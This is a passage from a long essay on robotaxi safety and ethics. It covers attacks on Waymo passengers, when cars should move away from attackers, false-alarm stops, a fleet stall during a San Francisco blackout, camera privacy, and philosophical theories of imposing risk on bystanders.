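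That record supports the safe stop, because a car that always yields to pedestrians probably avoids some crashes that a human driver would cause. But crash statistics leave out assaults and time spent trapped, so they do not measure how well Waymo protects its passengers from an attacker.

Some passengers feel safer without a driver even during an attack, when a driver could help them escape. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded the Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, and banged on the windows for about five minutes, demanding that he open up. He told Griffith that he felt safe inside. He thought a human driver might have panicked, made the confrontation worse or told him to hand over his wallet.

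Locked doors gave Sherman Watson much less protection on May 9, 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, two men stopped his Waymo in San Francisco, one by grabbing the bumper, then smashed its windows and climbed on it. Remote support declined his request to move the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn.

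Barmann wrote in July that Waymo had done little about the problem, and there appears to be no public sign that its policy has changed since. California requires robotaxi companies to plan for "hostile individuals", as the state's utilities commission noted in a letter to Waymo in August (CPUC, 2026). But this requirement does not settle whether the car may ever drive away from an attacker.

### The case for driving off

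SFist asked after the January attack whether the car should have tried to get away, even at the risk of hitting the man or a pedestrian. The case for the passengers starts from the ordinary right of self-defence, which allows someone facing an unjust attack to use necessary and proportionate force to escape. Fulop and his companions could not drive the car away themselves, because its software does not let riders take over. Waymo controlled their only good means of escape, so it arguably had a duty to use it for them.

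Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, says in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* that a human driver does more than drive and is "captain of the ship". If a computer that can only navigate traffic replaces the driver, nobody on board has the driver's other duties. We would blame a human taxi driver who had a clear way out and sat still for six minutes while a man threatened to kill the passengers.

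The weakest step in this argument is the claim that driving off was necessary. The doors and windows held in January, and the man eventually left, but neither the passengers nor the support staff could know that he would. Fulop believed the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window. In May the windows did break, and support still refused to move the car. If the company refuses whether or not the attackers are getting in, its policy ignores how much danger the passengers are in.

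### The case for never risking a person outside

A moving car can easily kill someone on foot, while a locked car usually keeps attackers out for a while. The person outside may also be innocent, and someone watching through a camera can misjudge what is happening. In July 2026, a Waymo representative told police that two passengers were firing what looked like a gun from a car window. Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* that the weapons were toys.

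A robotaxi company's mistakes matter more than a single driver's because the company writes one rule for every encounter its cars will have. Waymo's cars made 15 million trips in 2025. Suppose attackers strike on one trip in 100,000, and software detects 95% of the attacks but also raises a false alarm on one trip in 10,000. In a year it would detect about 143 attacks and raise about 1,500 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. If each alarm allowed the car to push past whoever was standing there, most of those people would have done nothing wrong.

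This is a strong objection to letting software drive at people, but a much weaker one to letting it move the car at all. A car can sound its horn, flash its lights or play a human voice without endangering anyone. It can also pull away slowly if the attacker is at the side window and the road ahead is clear, or reverse if he is in front and the road behind is clear. Moving is not perfectly safe, because someone holding on to the bumper could fall under the car, but an adult who knows the car is about to move can usually let go.

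A human could make the decision instead of the software. According to Koopman, Waymo has maintained that its remote staff cannot drive the cars in the conventional sense, though the company can send a person out to take the wheel. He doubts that an ordinary call-centre worker could understand an attack quickly enough to help, and suggests that a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better. The attacks on Fulop, Sorman-Nilsson and Watson lasted five to ten minutes, long enough for a trained person to look at the cameras and talk to the passengers. Koopman's doubt is reasonable when an attacker breaks a window within seconds.

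Remote driving could create a new danger. If staff can drive a car past people standing near it, an intruder who breaks into their system can too. The robot mowers that a researcher took over through a shared password show how poorly a company can protect such access. A maker could limit the danger by capping remote driving at walking pace and keeping the automatic brake active for anyone in the car's path. An intruder could still steal a car or leave it in the wrong place, but would find it much harder to run someone over.

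The most defensible policy is probably to never let software move the car towards a person on its own, but to let trained staff move it slowly into clear space when passengers face a credible threat of serious violence. Under that policy, the January car should have left if a path was clear, and the case for leaving was even stronger in May. Driving into an attacker should require more, such as attackers breaking in, no clear path in any direction, and a human who can see enough to be sure of both.

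Koopman adds that giving a human control raises questions of responsibility that the industry is not ready to answer. A company might refuse to move its cars partly because it expects more blame for injuring someone outside than for leaving passengers trapped, but that would not justify the refusal.

### A bystander, a protester, a child and a false alarm

If a bystander is standing behind the attacker and the car can escape only by pushing forward, it might hit both of them. The bystander threatens nobody, so the passengers' right to defend themselves against the attacker does not extend to injuring her. Even a bystander who cheers the attacker on, as people did in January, is not a threat that force could remove. The car may still leave in another direction if one is open.

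A protester who blocks the road is a different problem, because the passengers are stuck but nobody is trying to hurt them. Anderson and Shumailov predict that delivery drivers afraid for their jobs might walk in front of robot vehicles to stop them. A delay doesn't justify pushing through such a protest. The company should tell the passengers what is happening, let them out if they wish and leave the police to clear the road. A long blockade can become dangerous, for example if a passenger needs a hospital, but calling an ambulance is then better than driving through the protest.

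Philosophers disagree about whether people may use defensive force against attackers who are not to blame for what they do, such as a child hitting a vehicle's windows. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a person may kill even an innocent attacker if there is no other way to survive, because the attacker would otherwise violate the defender's right not to be killed. Jeff McMahan holds that people lose their protection against defensive force only if they are morally responsible for the threat, so a small child or a man in a psychotic episode keeps that protection.

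A robotaxi company rarely has to settle this dispute. A child beating on a window with his fists does not threaten the life of an adult inside, so Thomson's argument would not permit dangerous force either. Detectors also miss children far more often than adults, so a car that starts to leave a crowd could hit a child it has not detected.

In the last variation, a sensor wrongly reports an attack. A woman might pound on the window because the car is on fire or because someone has fallen in front of the wheels. Moving the car could then kill the person she is trying to save. This is a good reason for a human to speak with the people inside and outside the car before it moves, and for the car to sound a warning first.

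### Stopping for harmless objects

False alarms can be dangerous when the car stops as well as when it moves. Wan and colleagues looked for situations in which ordinary objects make driving software far too cautious. Their method, PlanFuzz, tests a car's planner rather than its sensors. For each driving situation, they specified conditions under which a car has no good reason to give up its manoeuvre. For example, boxes lying entirely beside the road should not make it stop. PlanFuzz then varied the position and movement of objects within those conditions and kept the variations that brought the planner closer to a wrong decision.

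Researchers tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine previously unknown weaknesses. Seven could make a car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulated attacks, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road kept a car stopped indefinitely on an empty street or before an empty junction.

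A safety margin can create a hazard. Apollo's planner added a margin around each stationary object, including those beside the lane. If the margins from both sides left less room than the width of the car, the planner treated the lane as blocked, even when the car would have fitted between the objects. A wider margin lowers the risk of scraping a parked bicycle but makes the car more likely to stop where a driver behind does not expect it.

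The study is several years old and did not test any robotaxi company's private software, but vehicles in service have shown similar behaviour. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that was delayed for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that did not block the road. The car sent two requests for help to remote staff, which made matters worse, and the company finally had to send a team. The planner may not have been the cause.

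Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, told Bell that vehicles cannot distinguish an object left by accident from one placed by an attacker. Deliberate false alarms are worse than accidental ones because an attacker can choose a spot where stopping is especially dangerous, such as a motorway exit.

People behind the car and people inside it bear much of this risk. Griffith cites a 2023 study in which self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, a result that Waymo disputes with its own data. Engadget reports that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered sprains and whiplash, most often because the cars braked sharply, in many cases for debris that was not there. Self-driving cars could have twice the rate of rear-end collisions and still have far fewer crashes overall, and most rear-end collisions in towns are mild. But when someone in the car behind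 is injured, a safeguard meant to protect one person has harmed another.

Many drivers follow too closely to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. They ought to leave more room, which is an argument for cautious braking, but a maker knows that many don't when it sets the threshold for braking. A car that is unsure about an object far ahead can slow down early and flash its hazard lights, then stop only if the doubt remains. This delays the car by a few seconds and warns the driver behind. It does not help when the object appears at close range, where the maker has to decide how likely a real obstacle must be before the car brakes hard.

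### When a whole fleet stops

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. From about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than usual, and some waited at junctions for an answer. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., according to its filing with the state's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026).

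Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among 829 cars between noon and 11 p.m. Reports often mistake these stops for cars and say that more than 1,500 cars were stranded. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which fits Waymo's percentage, though it also mistakes the stops for cars.

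Most of these stops may have done little harm, but SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The ambulance patient had not chosen to ride in a Waymo and gained nothing when it stopped as a precaution.

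A rule that works for one car can fail for hundreds because they all depend on the same staff. Suppose remote helpers can answer 20 requests a minute. At 19 requests a minute, the cars seldom wait long. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute, and after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting. At a city hearing in March, Waymo would not disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot estimate how many requests its staff can handle.

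Stopped cars can also trap one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some Waymos were blocking other Waymos, and that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The same commentary quotes Waymo as saying that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The driving software could therefore usually cope, and the shortage of human confirmation seems to have been the main weakness.

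Nobody attacked the cars that day, but an attacker could try to cause a similar halt on purpose. In one such attack, which Anderson and Shumailov call "stress jamming", someone floods an area with adversarial patterns so that many machines switch to their cautious mode at once. The safe stop would itself block the streets, so the attacker would not have to make any car crash. A fault inside a fleet can have the same effect. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block rescuers after an earthquake or during a fire.

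Waymo's defence of its conduct is partly convincing. The city had already asked people to stay at home, human drivers were also causing congestion, and a car that waits at a dark junction is less likely to hit someone than one that proceeds on a guess. But a firefighter can tell a human driver to pull onto the pavement, whereas moving a driverless car may require reaching someone on a busy telephone line. The company told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a month later, at the city hearing, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps".

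Waymo can now tell its whole fleet that an area has lost power, so that cars can pass dark signals without requesting human help. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it shifts some danger back to people crossing in the dark, who bear the risk if a car misjudges a doubtful junction that a human would previously have checked. The change may well be worthwhile, given how many signals the cars crossed without trouble, but it should be tested before the next blackout, including at junctions with pedestrians and cyclists.

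The remedy also covers only one cause of immobilised cars. Barmann quotes a letter from San Francisco's mayor saying that on July 4, 2026, Waymos struggled with growing traffic and crowds, and were immobilised in the lanes again by the end of the fireworks show. The mayor asked the state to make companies prove they can keep traffic moving before they deploy. Waymo replied that it had served some of the city's biggest events successfully.

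A requirement of this kind should cover where a car makes its safe stop. A car that can still drive should leave the junction and park out of the way before its battery or connection fails. Emergency crews need a simple way to move it, though city officials rightly object to doing the company's work. The operator also needs enough staff for days when many cars need help, or must take cars off the road before requests exceed what its staff can handle.

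### Attackers who move on

A maker that hardens its taxis may send attackers to somebody else's. Suppose that two fleets each face 50 attacks a year and that 70% succeed, so each suffers 35. The first fleet installs a defence that lets only 20% succeed. If its attackers carry on as before, it suffers 10 successful attacks and the total falls from 70 to 45. If a share *m* of its attackers switch to the second fleet, the total is

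45 + 25*m*

If half of the attackers switch to the second fleet, the total is 57.5, still a clear improvement, but the second fleet suffers 52.5 successful attacks instead of 35. If all of them switch, the total returns to 70, and the defence has moved all of the first fleet's attacks to other people. Total harm could rise if the second fleet carries more vulnerable passengers or drives faster.

Car theft offers a parallel. Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars without them. West Germany had required the locks on both old and new cars in the early 1960s, and theft fell overall. It also matters whether thieves can see a defence. In 1998 the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracking stolen cars, reduced theft even for owners who had not bought it. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so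 they had reason to avoid them all.

Attackers of robots may behave differently from thieves. A man who hates driverless cars might attack any of them, while someone with a grievance against Waymo has no reason to attack a Zoox car instead. A vandal who wants to smash something may choose a bus shelter. Car thieves want a car, so they are more willing to look for an easier one. Predictions based on theft could therefore overstate how many attackers switch targets.

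When one maker's defence diverts attackers to another maker's vehicles, the first maker can reasonably deny that it has wronged anybody. The attackers choose their victims, the second maker was free to install its own defence, and people don't wrong their neighbours by locking their front doors. But the second maker's passengers and the pedestrians near its vehicles had no say in whether it installed one. If a defence is easy to copy, a maker that keeps it secret for commercial advantage leaves them exposed for no good reason.

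Attackers would have fewer easy targets if all fleets met a common minimum standard of defence, or if makers shared their methods. But if every maker adopted the same model, one successful attack could work on every fleet. Makers can also publish honest figures for the whole fleet without marking which vehicles have a defence.

### Cameras that watch everyone nearby

Sorman-Nilsson felt reassured partly because the car's cameras were recording the men outside. A recording may deter people who fear being identified, and it can help the police afterwards. But it cannot hold a door shut, and the cameras did not deter the attackers in January or May. The burden falls on everyone who walks past, since the car films them whether or not they threaten anybody. Waymo's newest cars have 29 cameras, according to Jacobs in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*.

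Jacobs's account suggests that riders may get less protection from this than they expect. In January 2026, a burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo. When the police presented a warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the interior video, and it had blurred the faces in the exterior video to protect privacy. Nearly six months after the burglary, the police had not identified a suspect, and the Waymo account used for the ride had not helped.

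Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the recording of the attack on him. According to the same report, the police had recorded the case as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A recording that only the company can use protects its property better than it protects its passengers. The company may also have an interest in withholding a video that shows its support staff refusing to help.

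The two cases support opposite reforms. Clear images of faces and longer storage would have made the burglary easier to solve, but would also have given Waymo a more detailed record of thousands of innocent people. Watson's problem could be solved with less loss of privacy, because the video probably existed and he needed only a right to obtain it. The law could give that right to anyone injured or threatened, inside or outside the car. It could also require the company to keep the relevant minutes of video once someone reports an incident, and to delete everything else early.

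A fleet of a thousand cars passes through most of a city's streets every day, and a single company holds the footage. Defenders of the cameras reply that people on a public street have little privacy to lose, since shops and phones film them already. But a shop's camera covers only one doorway, whereas a fleet's footage can show where someone went after leaving a clinic or a political meeting. The risk grows if the company looks for suspicious behaviour and reports it. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* notes that Waymo's readiness to review footage and alert the police has already caused debate among privacy advocates.

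In the toy-gun case, the police detained two teenagers after a caller reported a gun. The caller had reason to act, because a real gun could have killed someone, but a mistaken report can lead the police to shoot the suspect. A company that calls the police should therefore say what the camera shows, how sure it is and what it could not check.

Cameras can also protect the public from the machines. Anderson and Shumailov expect widespread recording to help restrain companies whose robots harm or intimidate people. They would prefer people to complain through channels the robot's owner does not control, and they compare such recordings to citizens' videos of police misconduct. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot needs its video as much as a passenger under attack needs the vehicle's.

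## Exposing people to a risk they did not choose

A fleet with well-trained staff, sensible stopping rules and the best available defences still carries some risk. Nobody has found a complete defence, so a company that waits for one may never deploy its fleet. Whether it is acceptable to deploy without one depends partly on whether the people exposed have agreed to the risk. A company can at least ask its passengers, but it has no way to ask everyone its taxis will drive past.

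### What a passenger can agree to

Consent can make it acceptable to put someone in danger, as when a patient accepts the risks of an operation. The patient must know roughly what could go wrong and how likely it is, have a reasonable alternative, and be free to change her mind. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, stress that nobody can give informed consent without an accurate idea of the risk. They want developers to tell both passengers and pedestrians if a car is designed to put its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'.

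Accepting an app's terms of service falls well short of consenting to the risk of an attack. Most people accept the terms once, without reading them, and then ride for years while the company changes the software. A general warning about other people's behaviour would not tell even a careful reader that the car will stay put while a man punches its windows. Only one person accepts the terms, but that person may bring friends or children. A passenger who changes her mind during an attack cannot drive the car away or safely get out.

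A company could inform passengers better by giving them a short notice before the first ride and after every important change. In it, the company would explain that the car stops for anyone in its way and that support staff may refuse to move it, and would list the attacks its defences don't cover. A passenger who read this and still chose the taxi over a bus would have accepted the risks described. She would not have accepted carelessness by the company, and she could not accept risks on behalf of other people on the road, such as cyclists.

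The popularity of driverless cars is weak evidence that passengers have weighed the danger. Menon and Alexander cite a study from Singapore in which the people most likely to benefit from the cars, such as high-income city dwellers, were more willing to accept the risks. In another study they cite, people with low incomes were more inclined to trust machines than to question how they work.

Pedestrians do not consent to the risk just by using the street, because they have to get to work and school, and staying at home is not a reasonable alternative. Nobody asked them to consent to human drivers either, as Menon and Alexander acknowledge. If every bystander had to agree, any resident could veto all traffic, including ambulances. A city council can approve a fleet on the public's behalf and later withdraw its approval, but residents who opposed it have still not consented. Deployment therefore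 needs a justification that does not depend on bystanders' consent.

### A fleet that halves road deaths

In a hypothetical region of a million people, human drivers kill 100 people a year. A driverless fleet would cut this to 50, but each year there would be a 1% chance that attackers exploit a flaw shared by all the cars and kill 1,000 people in one day. That risk adds an average of ten deaths a year, for an expected total of 60.

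The change makes one resident worse off. She never rides in the taxis and seldom goes near traffic, so human drivers pose little danger to her. But the fleet's depot is beside her home, so she is as exposed to an attack as the average resident. The table shows each person's yearly chance of death per 100,000.

| | Human drivers | Fleet, ordinary crashes | Fleet, attack | Fleet, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
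| Average resident | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Woman beside the depot | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

### Counting lives

The simplest argument for deployment is that a fleet should enter service as soon as it is slightly safer than human drivers. Its premises are that a government should choose the policy with the fewest expected deaths, that a slightly safer fleet starts saving lives at once, and that waiting for a much safer one leads to more deaths than it prevents. Menon and Alexander cite a 2017 study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, argue for this policy and estimate that it would result in 500,000 fewer deaths over fifty years than a cautious policy.

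By this reasoning the region should deploy the fleet, because 60 deaths are fewer than 100. A break-even calculation like the one for a single defence shows that the fleet stops saving lives on average once the yearly chance of an attack exceeds 5%. Under this approach, it makes no difference that the attack's victims all die on the same day, and the woman beside the depot gets no special protection because the other residents gain far more than she loses. Menon and Alexander object that a total like this obscures who bears the risk.

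Counting lives could justify deploying a fleet that is more dangerous than human drivers today, if its makers expect it to improve enough later. The people killed early on would die for a benefit that might never arrive. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), co-author William Widen, a law professor, calls this approach "deployment on hope" and says it looks much like using people on the roads as guinea pigs.

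### A positive balance of risks

Fourteen experts, two of them from carmakers, wrote the twenty ethical rules in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) for Germany's transport ministry. The commission starts from the premises that protecting individuals comes before any calculation of overall benefit and that technology cannot yet prevent every accident. It concludes that the state may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, a "positive balance of risks", and that unavoidable residual risk is then no reason to refuse.

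The commission argues that software designed to keep the number of crash victims as low as possible can be justified if it lowers every road user's risk equally. This resembles counting lives, but the commission's reason for accepting some deaths is that the software was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those who later die, because nobody could have known who they would be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk in advance although it harms a few people.

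The argument doesn't work for the woman beside the depot, because the fleet raises her risk. Another of the commission's rules forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. But that rule is about unavoidable crashes, and an extra risk of 1 in 200,000 is hardly a sacrifice of that kind. The commission therefore leaves open whether a fleet may be licensed if it makes someone like her worse off.

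Under a separate rule on attacks, automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not cause "such harm as to lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". A thousand deaths in a day might well do that, even in a region where the fleet saves far more people over a century. Losing that confidence can lead to more deaths. If the region returned to human drivers for twenty years after the attack, ordinary crashes would kill another 1,000 people. But confidence is an odd thing to protect for its own sake, since makers would be free to risk more mass deaths if the public were not troubled by them.

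The commission asks how much safer than people a system must be, but doesn't answer. It says only that introducing automated driving "may be" ethically required, while a summary by the transport research centre iMOVE calls automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents.

### A fair system of risk-taking

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. An absolute right would make social life impossible, because driving, cooking and building all endanger somebody. He holds that a fair exchange of risks and benefits can override the right, but that a large benefit to other people is not enough. For example, two neighbours who both drive endanger each other, but both are better off than if neither could drive. Hansson concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part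 of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Most residents of the region gain from the fleet even if they never ride, because it makes the streets safer. They still gain despite the chance of a mass attack, as long as that chance is small and fairly evenly spread. The woman beside the depot is a harder case because the fleet by itself makes her worse off, though she probably benefits from the region's transport as a whole, which brings her food and would bring her an ambulance. Almost any new risk is acceptable if the "system" includes everything society does, but if it includes only the fleet, a single resident who is made worse off is enough to rule the fleet out.

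The requirement of fairness helps here. The ambulance would reach her just as quickly if the depot were somewhere else, so if the company could move it at modest cost, her other benefits from transport don't justify leaving it there. If every site would expose somebody, several small depots would at least spread the risk among more people.

The exchange is also less mutual than it would be between two neighbours who drive. Menon and Alexander point out that the maker of a driverless car takes on most of the responsibility for the car's driving decisions without personally facing the danger. The woman has no comparable way to endanger the company, so the company should have to offer her something else, such as a safer street or a say in where the cars park.

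### What each person could reject

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires people to act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two limits on reasonable rejection. People can object only on behalf of a single person, so a million people's headaches cannot be added together to outweigh one person's death. Nobody may reject a principle because of a burden if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else.

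These limits leave open the question of when to measure a burden. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this question with an example from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.

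Frick considers each child's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. If death scores 0, full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, each child's expected score is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. The second gives every child better prospects, so it is the one we can justify to all of them. The *ex post* view is based on the people who will end up harmed. About 1,000 children will die with the second vaccine, and each death is a far greater burden than a paralysed leg, so on this view we should choose the first. Rüger notes that Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

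The ex ante view supports deploying the fleet, because deployment lowers the average resident's yearly risk from 10 to 6 in 100,000. Frick assumes that each child's outcome is independent of the others', whereas an attack on the fleet would kill many people together. But he considers one person at a time, and her prospects are the same whether she would die alone or with 999 others. The ex ante view therefore gives no extra weight to a mass attack.

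The woman beside the depot can object to her extra risk of 0.5 in 100,000, but the average resident would face an extra 4 in 100,000 without the fleet, so her objection to the fleet as a whole fails. She has a much stronger objection to the depot. Endörfer cites an argument that people can reject a risky practice if a similar benefit is available at lower risk, so the company has to take reasonable precautions even when its fleet is acceptable overall.

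Endörfer borrows an example from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, in which an Amish farmer who never flies loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, so about ten such injuries are foreseeable. On the ex post view, a severe injury outweighs any single traveller's loss of convenience, which seems to rule out air travel unless the victims receive enough compensation. Fried (2015) objects in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualist principles that really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks.

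The fleet is easier to justify than air travel, because people would also die on the roads without it. The greatest individual burden is a death with or without the fleet, and Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break a tie between equal burdens, which favours the fleet if fewer people die with it. If the fleet only made journeys cheaper, the ex post view would count strongly against it.

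The ex post view is harder to apply to the attack. Endörfer counts a harm in full only if it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer it. The region's chance of an attack is 1% a year, so its future victims don't have a full objection yet. But if a hundred regions ran similar fleets with independent risks, the chance of at least one attack within five years would be over 99%. A national regulator would then have to count in full deaths that each region could discount, even though nobody's risk had changed. Some philosophers try to avoid such differences by requiring equal treatment for equal statistical losses, a principle Zameska discusses.

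The ex ante view also has a problem when nobody knows who will be harmed. Rüger imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You can let the villain shoot at the weak box, which kills the person inside, or at the other 25, which disfigures those hostages but leaves them at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If you can see who is in the weak box, both views favour saving her. If nobody knows who is in it, each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so the ex ante view favours letting the person in the weak box die. Rüger finds it absurd that the right choice should depend on whether the boxes are opaque.

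A maker could exploit the same reasoning by never testing whether its defence protects children as well as adults, then saying that everyone's prospects looked equally good. Frick partly answers this, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect someone to spend. The maker could test its defence cheaply on photographs that researchers have already labelled by age.

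James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice between the two views as a dilemma, because one makes most public policy hard to justify and the other is hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they live under. Counting both seems right for machines. The people a fleet kills have a stronger complaint than those it only exposes to risk, but living with that risk beside the depot is also a burden, even for someone no car ever hits.

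All four theories can support the fleet if the 1% estimate is right, though the German commission would first have to be satisfied that an attack would not destroy public confidence. The theories disagree mainly about the woman, and the company can avoid most of that disagreement by moving the depot. A company that refuses a cheap precaution can't defend itself by pointing out that the fleet saves lives overall, because the fleet would save those lives with the precaution too.

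### Human drivers as the yardstick

Most arguments for driverless cars reasonably compare them with the human drivers they replace. The comparison should be with people driving modern cars, because automatic emergency braking keeps making human drivers safer, as Koopman and colleagues observe. In 2018 a test vehicle run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's original safety system was switched off. In later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 scenarios and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.

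The safety expert Philip Koopman originally thought that driverless cars should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. Part of his reason was that the public sees the person a machine kills but not the people it saves. That alone is a poor reason to delay a fleet that saves lives. His better reason was that real roads may be harder than the tests, and a large margin allows for this. Widen points out that removing human error also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes, because machines make errors of their own.

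Averages are an especially poor guide to the risk of attacks, because one misleading sticker may fool every car with the same software. Human drivers differ in what they notice. Many sometimes make mistakes at once, in fog or on New Year's Eve, but no single trick could make all the drivers in a region misread a junction on the same morning.

Safety records provide very little evidence about such rare events. In the example, the fleet has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without a mass attack. But at the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without one would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26%, far above the 5% at which the fleet stops saving lives. Ruling out a 5% risk would take 59 years without a mass attack, and attackers would have changed their methods long before then.

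A regulator should therefore judge ordinary crashes against the record of human drivers and set a separate limit on how many people one attack could kill. If the region divided its cars among ten software designs with no shared flaws, each with its own 1% annual risk of a successful attack, the expected number of attack deaths would stay at ten a year. One attack would kill 100 people instead of 1,000, but the chance of an attack in a given year would rise to nearly 10%. The smaller attacks would be easier for hospitals to handle, and the region could learn from the first one before it had lost a thousand people.

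### When somebody intends the harm

Gill, Harshith and Jothimani (2023) observe in *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* that the usual argument for driverless cars assumes that people act in good faith. Deaths from attacks should count as much as other deaths, even though the attacker is to blame, because the harm to the pedestrian is the same. Nor does blaming the attacker cancel the maker's duty to take precautions, just as a thief's guilt doesn't excuse a bank that leaves its vault open.

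Some people would give deaths from deliberate attacks more weight than accidental deaths. A deliberate killing wrongs the victim in a way that an accident may not, and it spreads fear. However, if the extra weight were very large, attackers could force a region to give up a life-saving fleet merely by threatening to attack it. When deciding whether to deploy a fleet, it is more reasonable to count each death equally and add the effects of fear separately, including any return to more dangerous transport.

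The same rule has to apply to human driving. In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. A fair comparison counts crimes like this one, which a vehicle designed not to drive into pedestrians could prevent, as well as the different crimes that remote access to a fleet could make possible.

### Can a machine under attack outperform a person?

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, ask whether automated driving, when under attack, would still be better than human driving. They reviewed 14 published attacks and recorded what each required: knowledge of the model's internal settings, access to its output, control over the data entering it, or a physical object in the right place. They consider many of these requirements unrealistic because makers guard their models and training data.

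They then rated five levels of automation, from assistance with one task to driving anywhere without a human, on how easy an attack is, how fast the driver responds and recovers, and how well the driver adapts. More automation generally makes attacks easier, especially attacks that only disrupt the car. But they expect highly automated cars to recover and adapt better, and conclude that fully automated cars may outperform people in a wider range of situations.

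This is informed opinion, since the team tested no cars or drivers. Their ratings also assume that attackers have little access to the models. They expect highly automated cars to recover quickly because such cars should be able to operate anywhere, but during San Francisco's blackout some Waymos waited at junctions for human help. They suggest a practical test as future work. Human drivers and automated cars could go through the same junctions with the same altered signs while researchers count dangerous errors and unnecessary stops.

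### Putting the argument in writing

A *safety case* is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A taxi company might claim that its cars are acceptably safe at junctions even when someone has tampered with a sign. The company would have to show how often the camera misses such a sign, how often the map catches the error, and what the car does when both fail. A regulator can challenge any of these steps much more easily than a general assurance that the car is safe.

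Koopman and colleagues want a credible safety case before deployment. Koopman would also require companies to follow the industry's own safety standards and a cybersecurity standard, though he helped write one of them, UL 4600.

Menon and Alexander argue that an ordinary safety case can leave out the ethical choices. British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", but several designs may meet that test while exposing different people to risk. Suppose that passengers face a risk of 6 in 100,000 and pedestrians a risk of 4 in 100,000. One design reduces both risks by the same amount, to 4 and 2, while another leaves both groups with the same risk, 3. The two risks add up to 6 under either design. Menon and Alexander call a policy for making such trade-offs a *risk profile*, and want developers to state and defend it. The developer should also record who is exposed, what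 causes the danger, and when and where the harm would occur, since a traffic jam can harm a patient waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

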